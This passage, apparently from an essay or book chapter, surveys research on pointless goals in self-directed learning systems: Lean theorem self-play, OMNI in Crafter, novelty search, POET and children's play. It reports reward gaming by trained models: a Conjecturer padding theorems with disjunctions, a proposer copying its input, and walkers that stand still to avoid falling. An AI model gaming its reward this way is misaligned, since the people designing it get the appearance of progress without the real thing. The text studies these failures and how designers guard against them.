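Bailey, Wen and colleagues observed this drift in a long experiment, published in April 2026 as *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. They wanted a language model to prove as many as possible of 3,323 target theorems in Lean. Most came from a collection of grade-school to undergraduate mathematics problems, and the researchers had removed the easy ones and those that appeared to be false. Ordinary reinforcement learning stalls on the hardest targets because a model that never finds a proof never receives a reward.

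To provide easier practice, a model called the Conjecturer wrote one new theorem for each target that was still unsolved. It was instructed to write a simpler theorem that would help prove the target. Another model, the Solver, then made eight attempts at every target and every invented theorem, and the Lean compiler checked each proof. Both models started as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained to write Lean proofs.

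The Conjecturer's reward was the product of two numbers. One was the difficulty reward 1 − *s*, with nothing for theorems that the Solver never proved or for the easiest 30% of each batch. The other came from a third copy of the model, the Guide, which read the target and the invented theorem and gave three ratings:

- relevance to the target, from 0 to 5;
- complexity of the conclusion, from 0 to 4;
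- redundancy, which is 1 if the theorem contains unnecessary assumptions and 0 if it doesn't.

The Guide's score was relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy), or 0 if that sum was negative. A directly useful lemma with a simple conclusion and no unnecessary assumptions would score 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. Any theorem with a complexity of 3 or 4 scored 0, however relevant it was. The Guide's score was multiplied by the difficulty reward, so a 0 from the Guide made the total reward 0.

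Bailey and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. They compared the versions partly by fitting a curve to the share of targets solved so far and estimating where the curve would level off.

| Version | What guided the invented theorems | Result on the targets |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | An unsolved target, the difficulty reward and the Guide | Estimated limit of 67.1% |
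| Without the Guide | An unsolved target and the difficulty reward | Estimated limit of 65.5% |
| Frozen Conjecturer | An unsolved target, with no further training | Worse than without the Guide, better than the baseline |
| Without targets | The difficulty reward only | No better than the baseline |
| Baseline | No invented theorems | Estimated limit 7% below the full system's |

Without the Guide, the Conjecturer came to produce mostly disjunctions (statements of the form "A or B or C"). Fewer than 10% of the target theorems have disjunctive conclusions, but the share among the invented theorems rose to over 80% according to one passage of the paper and nearly 100% according to another. The invented theorems' conclusions also grew to almost ten times the targets' average length. In the full system, both measures stayed close to the targets' values.

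The paper compares two theorems that the systems wrote late in training for the same target. The full system assumed a particular order for some side lengths, a natural case to consider when proving the target. The version without the Guide wrote a convoluted string of alternatives.

Disjunctions probably earned high rewards because a disjunction is true if any one of its parts is. Adding parts makes a statement more likely to have a proof, but the Solver still has to find a provable part among the others. Adding parts is therefore an easy way to produce theorems that the Solver proves sometimes but not always. The compiler correctly accepted the proofs because the theorems were true.

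The version without the Guide also gave the Solver far more solvable problems to train on, yet it solved fewer targets. A laboratory that measured progress by how many new problems its system invented and solved would have concluded that removing the Guide was an improvement.

### A small gain from a large change

The Guide's benefit was modest. The difference between 67.1% and 65.5% is about 53 of the 3,323 targets. Both figures are extrapolations, and Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences of less than 1.1%, the amount by which the estimate varied when they refitted the curve to random halves of the data. Leaving out the last 30% of the main run lowered its estimated limit by 1.6%, about the same as the difference between the two versions. The full system had also solved more targets than the version without the Guide at every point in training, which is stronger evidence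 of a benefit.

The estimated score on the targets changed by less than two percentage points, even though the invented theorems changed almost beyond recognition. One reason is that the score was cumulative. Once the system had proved a target, that target stayed counted as solved, so worse practice problems could slow the score's growth but not lower it. Disjunctions took over late in the run, after the system had already solved many of the targets it would solve.

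A Conjecturer that kept learning and drifted into disjunctions still led to more solved targets than a frozen one, which is another reason not to exaggerate the damage. The frozen Conjecturer's theorems couldn't drift, but the Solver soon mastered the kinds of problem it produced and ran out of useful practice.

Giving the Conjecturer a target mattered more than having the Guide. The version without targets and the version without the Guide used the same difficulty reward and differed mainly in whether the Conjecturer saw an unsolved target before writing. The system clearly beat the baseline when the Conjecturer saw a target, but not when it didn't. Without a target, the Conjecturer wrote many theorems that were hard for the Solver, but training on them brought no improvement, even though the instructions had asked for theorems that were "interesting and mathematically meaningful".

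### Fifteen tasks among more than a thousand

An agent that only chooses among existing tasks can also spend practice on pointless goals. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. It treated 15 of the game's tasks, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe, as the interesting ones. It then added 90 numerical repeats, such as "collect 2 wood", with counts up to 10, and 1,023 extremely hard tasks that the agent always failed by design.

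An agent that picks tasks at random spends about 91% of its attempts on the impossible ones. A common remedy is to favour tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing, which researchers call learning progress. Zhang and colleagues kept two running averages of the success rate on each task, one that responded quickly and one that lagged behind, and measured

LP = |f(p_recent) − f(p_gradual)|, where f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p)).

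The function f gives more weight to changes at low success rates. A rise from 10% to 20% counts as about 0.19, while a rise from 80% to 90% counts as only about 0.015. On an impossible task, both averages stay at 0, so the agent learns not to attempt it.

Measuring learning progress doesn't filter out near-duplicate goals. As the agent gets better at finding wood, its success rates on "collect 2 wood", "collect 3 wood" and similar goals all change. Each goal therefore shows learning progress, and the agent uses practice time on it that could go to tasks that would teach it something different.

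Zhang and colleagues therefore added a filter based on the language model GPT-3. They gave the model a list of tasks the agent could already do well and used it to classify the other tasks as interesting or boring. They multiplied each boring task's chance of selection by 0.001. If every task had the same learning progress, all 90 repeats together would get less practice than a single interesting task. The table gives median results from ten runs. A task counts as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

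| How the agent chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | Interesting tasks and repeats learned (of 105) | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 | 10% |
| Learning progress | 9 | 55 | 52% |
| Learning progress and filter | 14 | 82 | 78% |

The filter greatly increased what the agent learned. If V consists of the 15 interesting tasks, recall rose from 60% (9 of 15) to 93% (14 of 15). But precision rose only from about 16% (9 of 55) to 17% (14 of 82). The agent with the filter also learned more of the repeats, presumably because an agent that is good at finding wood can usually find more of it. The filter helped by freeing practice time, but most of the goals the agent learned were still repeats.

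The random agent had the highest precision, at 75%, because it learned only four tasks. Low precision therefore doesn't always mean wasted effort. Learning to collect five pieces of wood takes little extra effort if the agent has to gather wood anyway to make a table.

The result is weaker evidence that the language model could recognise pointless tasks on its own. One of the three worked examples in the prompt marked "collect 2 wood" and "collect 3 wood" as uninteresting for an agent that could already collect wood, so the prompt already contained an example of the kind of repetition added to the game. The filter did about as well as a hand-written one that favoured the 15 chosen tasks.

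Zhang and colleagues also ran a shorter experiment with distractors that the examples didn't illustrate. They added every pair of interesting tasks as a combined task, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". The agent learned 11 of the 15 interesting tasks with the filter and 9 without it, so the model's judgement extended somewhat beyond the examples.

Another experiment added synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". GPT-3 labelled them boring, which would have been sensible for an agent that understood English. This agent had no knowledge of language and had to learn each wording separately, so the researchers counted synonyms of interesting tasks as interesting too. The filter made almost no difference to the total number of tasks learned, which was 307 with it and 302 without it. After the researchers told GPT-3 that the agent didn't recognise synonyms, the agent learned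 393.

### Adding penalties for pointless goals

If disjunctions and repeats are a problem, designers can penalize them. Let d(g) be the reward for a goal of suitable difficulty. Designers can list faults, let bᵢ(g) be 1 if goal *g* has fault *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and subtract a penalty λᵢ for each fault:

r(g) = d(g) − Σᵢ λᵢbᵢ(g)

The penalties discourage every fault on the list. But if a goal is pointless in a way that nobody listed, every bᵢ(g) is 0 and the goal earns its full reward. Penalizing the known faults even makes such goals more attractive by comparison. Designers have to anticipate each fault they want to penalize, just as they have to anticipate what a success check should test.

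Designers can partly solve this problem by watching what the system does. Bailey and colleagues wrote the Guide's instructions during a long trial run, repeatedly reading the invented theorems, identifying flaws and telling the Guide to mark them down. The resulting rules were fairly simple and kept disjunctions rare throughout the main experiment. This is good evidence that penalties work against faults designers have already seen, but weaker evidence that a list fixed before the first run would work.

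Changing the reward can also introduce a new fault. *CompassPlay* (2026) used the same 3,323 targets but replaced the difficulty reward. Its proposer sees a target that the solver has already proved and writes a new theorem. The system then compares the direction in which training on the new theorem's proof would change the solver's parameters with the direction for the original proof. The reward is higher when the two directions are closer, which is meant to favour theorems that teach relevant skills.

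The original theorem is the one whose proof has the most similar effect, so the proposer learned to copy it. By round 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies of what the proposer had just read, and in an earlier sample 77.5% were identical apart from their names and spacing. With the ordinary difficulty reward, near-copies had fallen below 1% by round 40. Someone listing faults by watching the system with that ordinary reward would have had little reason to put copying near the top.

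The researchers then multiplied the reward by 1 − J, where J is the share of distinct words and symbols that the two theorems have in common. A theorem with J = 0.9 therefore keeps only a tenth of its reward. Near-copies stayed below 0.5% from round 60 onwards. After 150 rounds the system had solved 2,031 targets, compared with 2,010 with the difficulty reward, though the researchers ran each method only once. Rewarding novelty alone also eliminated copying, but the resulting theorems were not especially useful, leaving the solver on average about eight targets behind the difficulty reward.

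Designers can reuse penalties from earlier projects. The Guide in the earlier experiment already gave a relevance of 0 to theorems that differed from the target only in their names, so a designer who knew its instructions could have foreseen the copying. Lists of faults can therefore improve as researchers share their findings, but they still cover only faults that someone has seen or imagined.

The same limit applies to automatic filters. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) describes LeanConjecturer, a system that discards theorems that Lean's built-in procedures can prove. Of more than 12,000 candidates, about 3,700 were valid and passed this test. This is a reasonable way to remove trivial theorems, but a long, useless disjunction would still pass if those procedures failed to prove it. The paper also reports that only a little over half of a batch of 792 generated conjectures were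 unique, so duplicates need a separate filter.

### When a penalty is too broad

Designers could broaden their penalties to catch faults they haven't thought of, but this would also penalize valuable goals. For example, a ban on disjunctions would exclude "Every whole number is even or odd". The Guide's instructions therefore permit disjunctions whose alternatives are closely related. Recognizing these takes judgement, so the researchers used a language model instead of counting the word "or", although language models also make mistakes in this role.

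A penalty that suits one designer's aims can easily conflict with another's. In the Crafter experiment, Zhang and colleagues classed any combination of two known tasks as boring, so a penalty on combinations would help. The same penalty would remove much of what Colas and colleagues wanted in the kitchen experiment, where they encouraged their agent to combine actions, as in "slice and cook an orange ingredient", and counted the results as evidence of more interesting goals.

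There is also a theoretical argument against trying to eliminate every pointless goal. In the model that Li and colleagues analyse, the existing literature contains a share α of all valuable statements, and a generator is meant to produce as many valuable statements as possible. For the family of cases they study, a generator that produces only finitely many trivial statements can cover at most α/2 of the valuable ones. If it may produce infinitely many trivial statements, the best possible coverage rises to 1 − α/2.

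Suppose the literature contains 60% of all valuable statements. A generator that eventually stops producing trivia can then cover at most 30% of them, while one that never stops can cover 70%. The extra 40% is valuable statements that nobody has recorded. To reach them, the generator has to try statements without knowing whether they are valuable, and some turn out to be trivial.

The necessary trivia can become very rare, since about √N trivial statements among the first N are enough, or 1,000 in the first million. The result shows that a penalty strict enough to stop all pointless activity could also stop most discoveries, and that tolerating a little is very different from tolerating the 80% of disjunctions in the theorem experiment. But it concerns what an idealised generator can achieve in the long run, in the worst case, so designers can't use it to decide how much pointless activity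 to allow in a kitchen.

### Pointless for which purpose

If designers can say what the invented goals are for, they don't need to list every way a goal could be pointless. The Guide was supposed to give a low relevance rating to any theorem that didn't help solve the target, whether it was a disjunction, a repeat or something nobody had seen before. Showing the Conjecturer an unsolved target served the same purpose and contributed more than the Guide did.

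That purpose has to come from outside the checker. The Lean compiler receives a theorem and a proof, and its result would be the same if the 3,323 targets didn't exist. In Crafter, the program that checks whether an agent has collected nine pieces of wood has no information about which 15 tasks the researchers found interesting. They found collecting nine pieces boring because they wanted an agent with many different skills, but it would be the most useful task on the list for someone who needed nine pieces of wood.

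The same goal can therefore be pointless for one purpose and worthwhile for another, such as play or learning. Bailey and colleagues call the theorems the Conjecturer wrote without targets "completely useless for solving more target problems". Their experiment did not test whether a mathematician would find any of them interesting. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) addresses that question to help discovery systems select results mathematicians would care about.

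An agent that chooses its own goals usually has no list of targets to measure relevance against. Colas and colleagues could not have told their kitchen agent that a goal was useful only if it helped with the 69 test goals, because they wanted to find out what it would learn without them. If they had, refrigerating the yellow apple would have counted as pointless unless it made one of those 69 goals easier.

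## Who can say that a goal is pointless

People pursue many goals that help with nothing else. Davidson and colleagues mention Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space of one supermarket car park. As tasks for an agent, "park in space 1", "park in space 2" and so on would look much like the numerical repeats in Crafter. Yet Wild thought the goal worth pursuing, and it isn't obvious that anyone else can say he was wrong.

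Judging which goals are pointless is a serious difficulty for the argument about them. The toy example stipulated that 90 of the cluttered agent's goals were pointless, but with real goals somebody has to decide, and a goal that looks pointless may still be worth having. Someone may enjoy it as play, pursuing it may teach something, or it may later prove useful.

### Obstacles that players accept

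The philosopher Bernard Suits built apparent pointlessness into his definition of a game. As Cloos and colleagues summarise his view, playing a game means voluntarily taking on unnecessary obstacles. A golfer who walked up to the hole and dropped the ball in wouldn't be playing golf. Nobody needs the ball to be in the hole, but golfers value getting it there under the rules, so the existence of an easier way doesn't make their goal pointless. A success check based only on the ball's final position would pass the golfer who carried it there, because it wouldn't test whether she followed the rules that make the goal worth pursuing.

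In *Not Playing by the Rules*, Chu and Schulz (2023) tested whether children take on such obstacles when no one gives them rules. They asked 38 four- and five-year-olds to fetch things in two rooms. In one room, a box of stickers stood at the centre of a spiral path marked on the carpet. The other room had pencils in a cup within easy reach and more on the wall, some so high that a child had to jump for them. Each child fetched one item to help an adult and the other as part of a game.

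When the adult asked for help, 31 of the 38 children (82%) took the easy way, but when the adult suggested a game, 25 of them (66%) made the task harder for themselves. One walked the spiral backwards, and another went round it five times. The difference was clear for the stickers, where 12 of 19 children took a harder route in play and none did when helping. For the pencils, 13 of 19 did so in play and 7 of 19 when helping, a difference that could be due to chance.

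The children were acting deliberately. All 13 who went for a pencil on the wall reached straight up for it, and 11 of the 12 who made the stickers harder to get kept to the spiral. Many of their steps on the spiral look wasted to an observer who thinks the goal is just to get the stickers, but almost none do if the goal is to get them by following the spiral. *Explore, Exploit, Create*, a study of free play in adults and children, proposes that distinctively human play often consists mainly of creating new goals like this one.

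If an agent always puts an apple down exactly three steps after picking it up, its consistency shows that it follows a rule, but not that the rule is worth having. The obvious difference between this agent and a child who makes up such a rule is that the child is presumably having fun. Cloos and colleagues leave open whether a machine can have fun, and look instead for behaviour that theorists associate with play, such as self-made rules, repetition with variation, and make-believe. Agent 10's clock face, with the agent itself as the hour hand, fits that description well.

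People can therefore recognise the clock face as play without deciding what the agent experiences, and that is enough for it not to count as pointless. Even young children recognise play from behaviour. Chu and Schulz showed 24 children three stories in which two characters did the same errand, one of them inefficiently, and asked who was playing. Fourteen children picked the inefficient character in all three stories, and another nine did so in two. The researchers acknowledge that the inefficient actions were also more eye-catching, so efficiency may not have been the only cue.

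A child could easily turn the apple rule into a counting game too. Play can make almost any goal worthwhile, but only if someone is playing, and the wording of a goal doesn't show whether anyone is.

### What a nonsense goal can teach

A learner may benefit even from a goal it cannot achieve. In *A Song of Ice and Fire*, Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained agents in the kitchen of ScienceWorld, a text game with simple physics. The researchers were interested in 14 goals, ranging from opening the freezer to freezing and boiling water. They gave one agent these goals and 100 nonsense ones, each involving a substance with a made-up name. The agent drew its goals at random, so about 88% of its attempts aimed at something that didn't exist.

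A program relabeled each attempt afterward with any of the 14 real goals that the agent had reached. The table compares this agent with four others, using scores averaged over ten runs. The hard goals are those that require the agent to get water first.

| How the agent got its goals | Relabeling | Score on all 14 goals | Score on hard goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose goals it reached about half the time | The 14 goals | 87.3 | 76.4 |
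| Chose at random from goals it had reached | The 14 goals | 71.9 | 50.5 |
| Received 14 real and 100 nonsense goals | The 14 goals | 67.7 | 42.0 |
| Received the 14 real goals | None | 4.2 | 0 |
| Chose at random from goals it had reached | Everything it achieved | 0 | 0 |

The agent with the nonsense goals did slightly worse than the one that chose at random from its own achievements, but scores varied too much between runs for the difference to be significant. The nonsense-goal agent did much worse than the top agent, which chose goals of medium difficulty. But the top agent also had two extra ways of exploring, and an agent that had both but chose its goals at random scored 77.8. Choosing goals of medium difficulty may therefore account for only about half of the top agent's lead.

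Teodorescu and colleagues attribute the result to the varied behaviour that random goals produce. When asked for an imaginary substance, the agent still did something, and different requests led it to do different things. Sometimes it turned on the tap, and the relabeling then recorded that it had found water. Any other meaningless phrase would presumably have worked as well, so the benefit came from the attempt and the feedback rather than from the goal.

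The feedback also depended on a list of goals that people had already judged worth learning. Without it, an agent that received only sensible goals learned almost nothing. The relabeling program for the agent in the bottom row named everything the agent achieved. That agent collected roughly 50,000 goals, many of them trivial ones about containers inside other containers. These crowded the 14 real goals out of its practice, and it had scored nothing when the researchers stopped it after half the usual training. By contrast, the nonsense goals did little harm, probably because the agent could never achieve them and so never stored them as successes to learn from.

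It can be hard to tell from outside whether a goal is teaching a learner anything. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of someone trying to open a combination lock. Every attempt fails until the last, so a success check returns an unbroken row of zeros, but each failure rules out one combination. They measured what was left to explore as

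1 − (sequences tried) / (sequences possible)

until the person found the solution, and as 0 after that. In their potion-brewing game, a recipe with two ingredients had 12 possible sequences, so a player who had failed nine times in nine different ways had only a quarter of them left. This hidden progress explained the players' choice of goals better than visible improvement did. A tester with only the record of successes would have seen no reason to persist with a potion that the player had nearly worked out.

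### Steps that seem to lead away from the goal

Some goals are useful only for what they make possible later. *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) showed how badly a search can do if it rewards only visible progress. Lehman and Stanley evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. In one version, networks were more likely to reproduce the closer the robot finished to the end point. But the maze had dead ends that ran close to the end point, so this rewarded networks for getting the robot stuck in them.

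In the other version, novelty search, the end point played no part in deciding which networks reproduced. A network did well if its robot finished somewhere new, which the researchers measured as

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is the robot's final position, μ₁ to μₖ are the *k* nearest positions where other robots had finished, and dist is the distance between two positions. On the harder of two mazes, novelty search produced a robot that reached the end point in 39 of 40 runs. Rewarding closeness to the end point worked in only 3 of 40 runs, which was no better than choosing the parents at random (4 of 40).

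In that maze, the route to the end point first led away from it. A robot that finished in a distant corner looked like a failure by the usual measure, but its descendants could go further. Woolley (2012) argues more generally that stepping stones often don't resemble the final objective. The mid-jump throw on the island, which began as an experiment, is similar.

Not every odd goal is a stepping stone. Novelty search needed about 35,000 attempts on average to solve the harder maze, and most of them probably contributed nothing to the solution. Lehman and Stanley accept that nobody can know in advance which stepping stones are the right ones. Their method keeps anything sufficiently different from what came before, so its results depend heavily on how the designer measures difference. An agent that collects a seventh piece of wood and then an eighth does something new each time if its behaviour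 is described by how many pieces it holds, but not if it is described by the kinds of object it can make. The maze robots couldn't keep producing this sort of novelty forever because there were only so many places where they could finish.

### How people rated invented games

Another way to find out whether a goal is pointless is to ask people, as Davidson and colleagues did for the 98 bedroom games they had translated into programs. Online participants had invented the games. Each participant explored the room for as long as they liked, then described a one-player game, including any preparation and how to score it. They could try the game and revise it.

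To generate new games, the researchers needed a measure of how human-like a program was. They made 1,024 damaged copies of each of the 98 games, each time replacing a random part with something else the programming language allowed. They described every program by 89 features, such as its length, whether any of its conditions were redundant, and whether people had ever done what it required. A program's score was a weighted sum of its features, with weights that ranked the real games above the damaged copies.

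A search procedure then repeatedly altered programs and kept the highest-scoring one of each kind. It sorted games into 2,000 kinds by the activities they involved, such as throwing balls or stacking blocks. The human games belonged to only 47 of these kinds. A generated game is "matched" if it belongs to one of the 47 and "unmatched" if it doesn't.

In one unmatched game, the player is supposed to stack blocks and throw golf balls so that they come to rest in a bin. The score, which a computer could easily calculate, is the number of correct stacks minus four times the number of golf balls in the bin, so the player does best by leaving the golf balls alone.

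One hundred new participants rated human, matched and unmatched games without knowing which were which, giving 892 sets of ratings, each covering seven qualities on five-point scales. The human and matched games did not differ significantly on any quality, but that doesn't show that they were equally good. The human games were rated 0.14 points more fun to play, with a standard error of 0.27, so the true difference could plausibly be from about 0.4 points in favour of the matched games to about 0.7 in favour of the human ones.

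Besides being less fun and less human-like, the unmatched games were rated about a point harder to understand than the human ones. But the raters did not find them significantly less creative or significantly less helpful for learning to interact with the room. Someone who wants games that people will enjoy therefore has good reason to reject most of the unmatched games, but there is much less reason to reject them if the goal is for an agent to learn about its surroundings.

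The ratings are good evidence that people can tell groups of goals apart and that a program can partly predict their opinions, since games with higher computed scores also seemed more fun and more human-like. They are much weaker evidence about any single game, because the raters didn't agree much with one another, and a game with a mediocre average may have had a few enthusiasts. Games with higher computed scores also seemed less creative, probably because games score higher the more typical they are of the 98 examples. Gareth Wild's project would probably not score well. The raters judged whether games were fun, clear or creative, not whether they were worth anyone's time.

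### Three standards and two goals

Calling a goal pointless could mean that nobody would choose it, that it serves no stated purpose, or that achieving it doesn't help with anything later. The table applies each standard to two goals for an agent: collecting seven pieces of wood when it can already collect six, and drawing a clock face in blocks.

| It is pointless if... | Seven pieces of wood instead of six | A clock face in blocks |
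|---|---|---|
| nobody would choose it | Probably not pointless: someone might want to beat a record of six | Not pointless: people make sundials and floral clocks for pleasure |
| it serves no stated purpose | Pointless if the purpose is a variety of skills, but not if a building plan needs seven | Pointless if the purpose is to build towers, but not if it is play |
| it leads nowhere later | Probably pointless: the seventh piece takes the same skill as the sixth | Unknown: it may improve the precise placing of objects |

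The standard of choice has to be that a goal is pointless if no person would choose it. An autotelic agent chooses all its goals, so if its own choices counted, none of its goals could be pointless. But it is almost impossible to show that nobody would choose a goal. None of the 98 bedroom games involved stacking balls. If their inventors had been a random sample of the population, this would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of people would invent such a game, which could still be as many as 30,000 people in a city of a million. Some people do enjoy balancing golf balls on top of one another. A survey can show that a goal is unpopular, but excluding unpopular goals would rule out many hobbies.

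The standard of purpose is the easiest to apply and can be used before the agent spends any time on the goal. But the result depends on who states the purpose, as with the nine pieces of wood in Crafter. A language model can produce a purpose for almost anything on request, so an agent's own claim that it is collecting wood to practise counting should carry little weight. Golf would also be pointless under this standard unless play counts as a purpose.

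The standard of later use differs in that a single use shows that a goal was not pointless, but no amount of waiting can show that it was. Cloos and colleagues could look for uses by erasing an agent's notes on drawing, as they did with the mid-jump throw, and seeing whether it becomes worse at anything else. But that would reveal only the uses they thought to test. Play that teaches nothing, such as a fifth trip round the spiral, would also count as pointless by this standard.

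An agent that has to decide what to practise can't wait for later uses to appear, so it needs a forecast. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) points out that most measures of how interesting something is can be calculated only after the learner has done the work. It defines interest as the further progress a learner can expect, where progress means finding a shorter description of everything it has observed. In the paper's idealised model, the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one. If an agent learned nothing from its fourth, fifth and sixth pieces of wood, the seventh is unlikely to teach it much, but the agent has no such reason to expect little from its first clock face.

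People may be poor judges of whether a goal helps a machine learn. Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that what helps a person learn may not help a machine, because the two start with different knowledge and learn differently. The Crafter agent that had to learn "gather wood" separately from "collect wood" is a simple example. People can better judge whether a goal would be enjoyable or useful to people.

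The three standards disagree about the clock face, so it would be rash to call it pointless. The case against the seventh piece of wood is much stronger, though a building plan that needed seven pieces would overturn it. If every goal had some worth to someone, the cluttered agent's precision would be 100%, the same as the broad agent's. Hardly anyone would be indifferent between the two, though, because 90 small variations on moving an apple are worth far less than 90 different things that people want done. People would then disagree about how much each goal is worth.

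## What must be added to a check score

A tester can learn more about an agent than its check score shows without first deciding how much every goal is worth. One approach is to treat the checks as an entry condition. The tester drops the agents that fail and compares the rest only on other evidence. Researchers in evolutionary computation, which develops programs by repeatedly copying, altering and selecting them, have worked with such entry conditions since 2010.

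### A gate followed by a ranking

Novelty search, the method that rewarded maze robots for finishing somewhere new, worked partly because the maze had walls. A robot that can leave the maze can finish in endless new places, almost all of them useless. Lehman and Stanley addressed this in *Revising the Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (2010) by adding a minimal criterion, such as staying inside the maze. Only candidates that meet it may reproduce, and the most novel of those have the advantage. The idea comes from nature, where all successful organisms meet the same basic requirement, to survive and reproduce, in very different ways.

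*Say "Sul Sul!" to SimSim, A Sims-Inspired Platform for Sandbox Game AI* (2020) applied the method to houses for a game modelled on The Sims. When a house needed a quality score of at least 0.1 or 0.2 to reproduce, novelty search found a variety of houses with a slight loss of quality. With no minimum, it found more novel houses, but their average quality fell after the first generation and stayed low, at 0.033. The minimum itself explains some of this difference, because barring low-scoring houses from reproducing raises the average.

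The strictness of the gate made little difference to the houses, but it can matter a great deal. *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) varied it in Chromaria, a simulated world of creatures with coloured bodies. To reproduce, a creature has to move away from its birthplace and plant itself where the colours on the ground resemble its own. The researchers ran each version for 350,000 reproductions, sorted the creatures' body colours into 216 bins and counted how many bins the population filled over a run.

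| Required colour match | Runs | Bins filled, on average | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 51 | Very little change |
| 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 | Steady, orderly change |
| 75% | 10 | 216 | The widest range of behaviour |
| None | 10 | 216 | Creatures stopped planting, and change came to a halt |

The last two versions filled the same number of bins, so on colour count alone the world without a gate would score as high as the liveliest one. But in the world without a gate, creatures took to crashing into walls, and the whole breeding population eventually lost the ability even to try to plant. Both a gate and a measure of variety are therefore needed.

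These gates operate during evolution, so they affect what evolves. The kitchen researchers never gave LMA3 their 69 checks, so even a strict list couldn't have narrowed what it learned. A list could have that effect if a laboratory used it to decide which agents to develop further.

A gate can also become stricter over time. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) describes one that starts at the lowest possible score, so that every candidate passes, and rises as the population improves. A parameter P sets how strict the gate is, from 0, where every candidate passes, to 1, where only the highest scorer does. At P = 1, selection depends only on the score, and novelty has no effect.

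### Gates for problems

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) applies a check to problems instead of solutions. POET invents obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker and trains a separate walker on each. A walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points. A new course enters the collection only if a walker already scores between 50 and 300 on it, which excludes courses that are too hard or too easy. If too many courses pass, POET needs another criterion to choose between them. The paper's general description prioritizes the most novel courses, but its account of the experiment prioritizes those with the lowest scores.

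POET's walkers solved courses that directly trained walkers could not. On three of these courses, the best scores from five attempts at direct training were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The directly trained walkers had learned to stop in front of obstacles, because a walker that stands still can't fall.

POET's gate tests only whether a course has the right difficulty. That was enough because the designers had restricted the courses to gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground, so almost any course of suitable difficulty gave useful practice in walking. The theorem-writing system described earlier had far more freedom, and its difficulty reward led it to write long disjunctions.

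In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (Brant and Stanley, 2017), mazes evolve alongside the neural networks that solve them, and neither are ranked. A network may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one network solves it. A single run produced a broad range of mazes and successful routes, although the method did not measure novelty. Wang and colleagues point out that once a network has solved a maze, there is no pressure to solve it better. The same is true of any entry condition, so a tester who cares how well an agent performs has to measure that separately.

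### Counting kinds of goal

The simplest thing to measure in the agents that pass is the variety of their goals. For the kitchen agents, Colas and colleagues used Hill numbers, which ecologists use to measure the diversity of species. The researchers took the stem of the first word in each goal description as the goal's species, so "cutting the apple" belongs to the species "cut". If p_s is the share of an agent's goals that have stem *s*, its diversity is

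D^q = (Σ_s p_s^q)^(1/(1−q))

The number *q* determines how much influence common stems have. When *q* is 0, every term in the sum is 1, so D⁰ is just the number of different stems. The formula is undefined at *q* = 1, but as *q* approaches 1 it approaches

D¹ = exp(−Σ_s p_s ln p_s)

which is the number of equally common stems that would be as varied as the actual mixture. Suppose an agent has 100 goals that use five verbs, with 20 goals for each. Both D⁰ and D¹ are 5. If 96 of the goals use one verb and the other four verbs have one goal each, D⁰ is still 5. But the sum in D¹ is now 0.96 × 0.041 + 4 × 0.01 × 4.605, or about 0.223, and exp(0.223) is about 1.25. The agent does little more than one kind of thing, and D¹ reflects this.

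Synonyms can again hide a lack of variety in the goals, for example if all 96 are about picking things up but the agent describes 24 of them with each of "pick up", "grab", "take" and "lift".

| The 100 goals | D⁰ | D¹ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 for each of five verbs | 5 | 5 |
| 96 for one verb, one for each of four others | 5 | 1.25 |
| The same goals, with four synonyms for the main verb | 8 | 4.73 |

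The agent's behaviour hasn't changed, but D¹ is now almost as high as for an agent that does five different things equally often. Colas and colleagues note that the opposite error is also possible, because the same stem can cover different behaviour.

Some first words don't refer to an action. LMA3's goals include "aim to use all three types of potatoes in the dish" and "choose to place an ingredient on a dining chair instead of the counter". Under the first-word rule, these belong to the species "aim" and "choose", so "aim to slice a potato" would count as a different kind of goal from "slice a potato".

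A tester can reduce these errors by grouping goals according to behaviour. If every recorded attempt that achieves "grab the apple" also achieves "pick up the apple", and vice versa, the two probably belong together. This takes more work than comparing first words, and it would still merge two different goals that happen to coincide in that environment.

Even with better grouping, diversity would not measure whether goals are worthwhile. An agent rewarded for a high D¹ could earn the reward by spreading pointless goals evenly over many kinds of action.

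### Resemblance to people

If "human-relevant" means what people usually care about, a tester can compare the agent with people directly. Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, did this for game-playing agents. They collected more than two billion time steps from seven agents in three Atari games and five agents in Minecraft, including one that acted at random and one that did nothing. They shrank each screen image to 8 × 8 pixels with four levels of brightness, so that nearly identical screens counted as the same. An agent's similarity to people was then the overlap between the images it saw and the images in recordings of human players:

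S = (distinct images that both saw) / (distinct images that either saw)

The researchers compared this with the game's own reward and with three measures that need neither a reward nor a human recording. Input entropy is high when an agent sees many different images about equally often. Information gain estimates how much the agent's experience reveals about how the game works. Empowerment measures how much the agent's actions influence what it sees next. The table gives the correlations across 26 combinations of agent and game.

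| Measure | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Game reward | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

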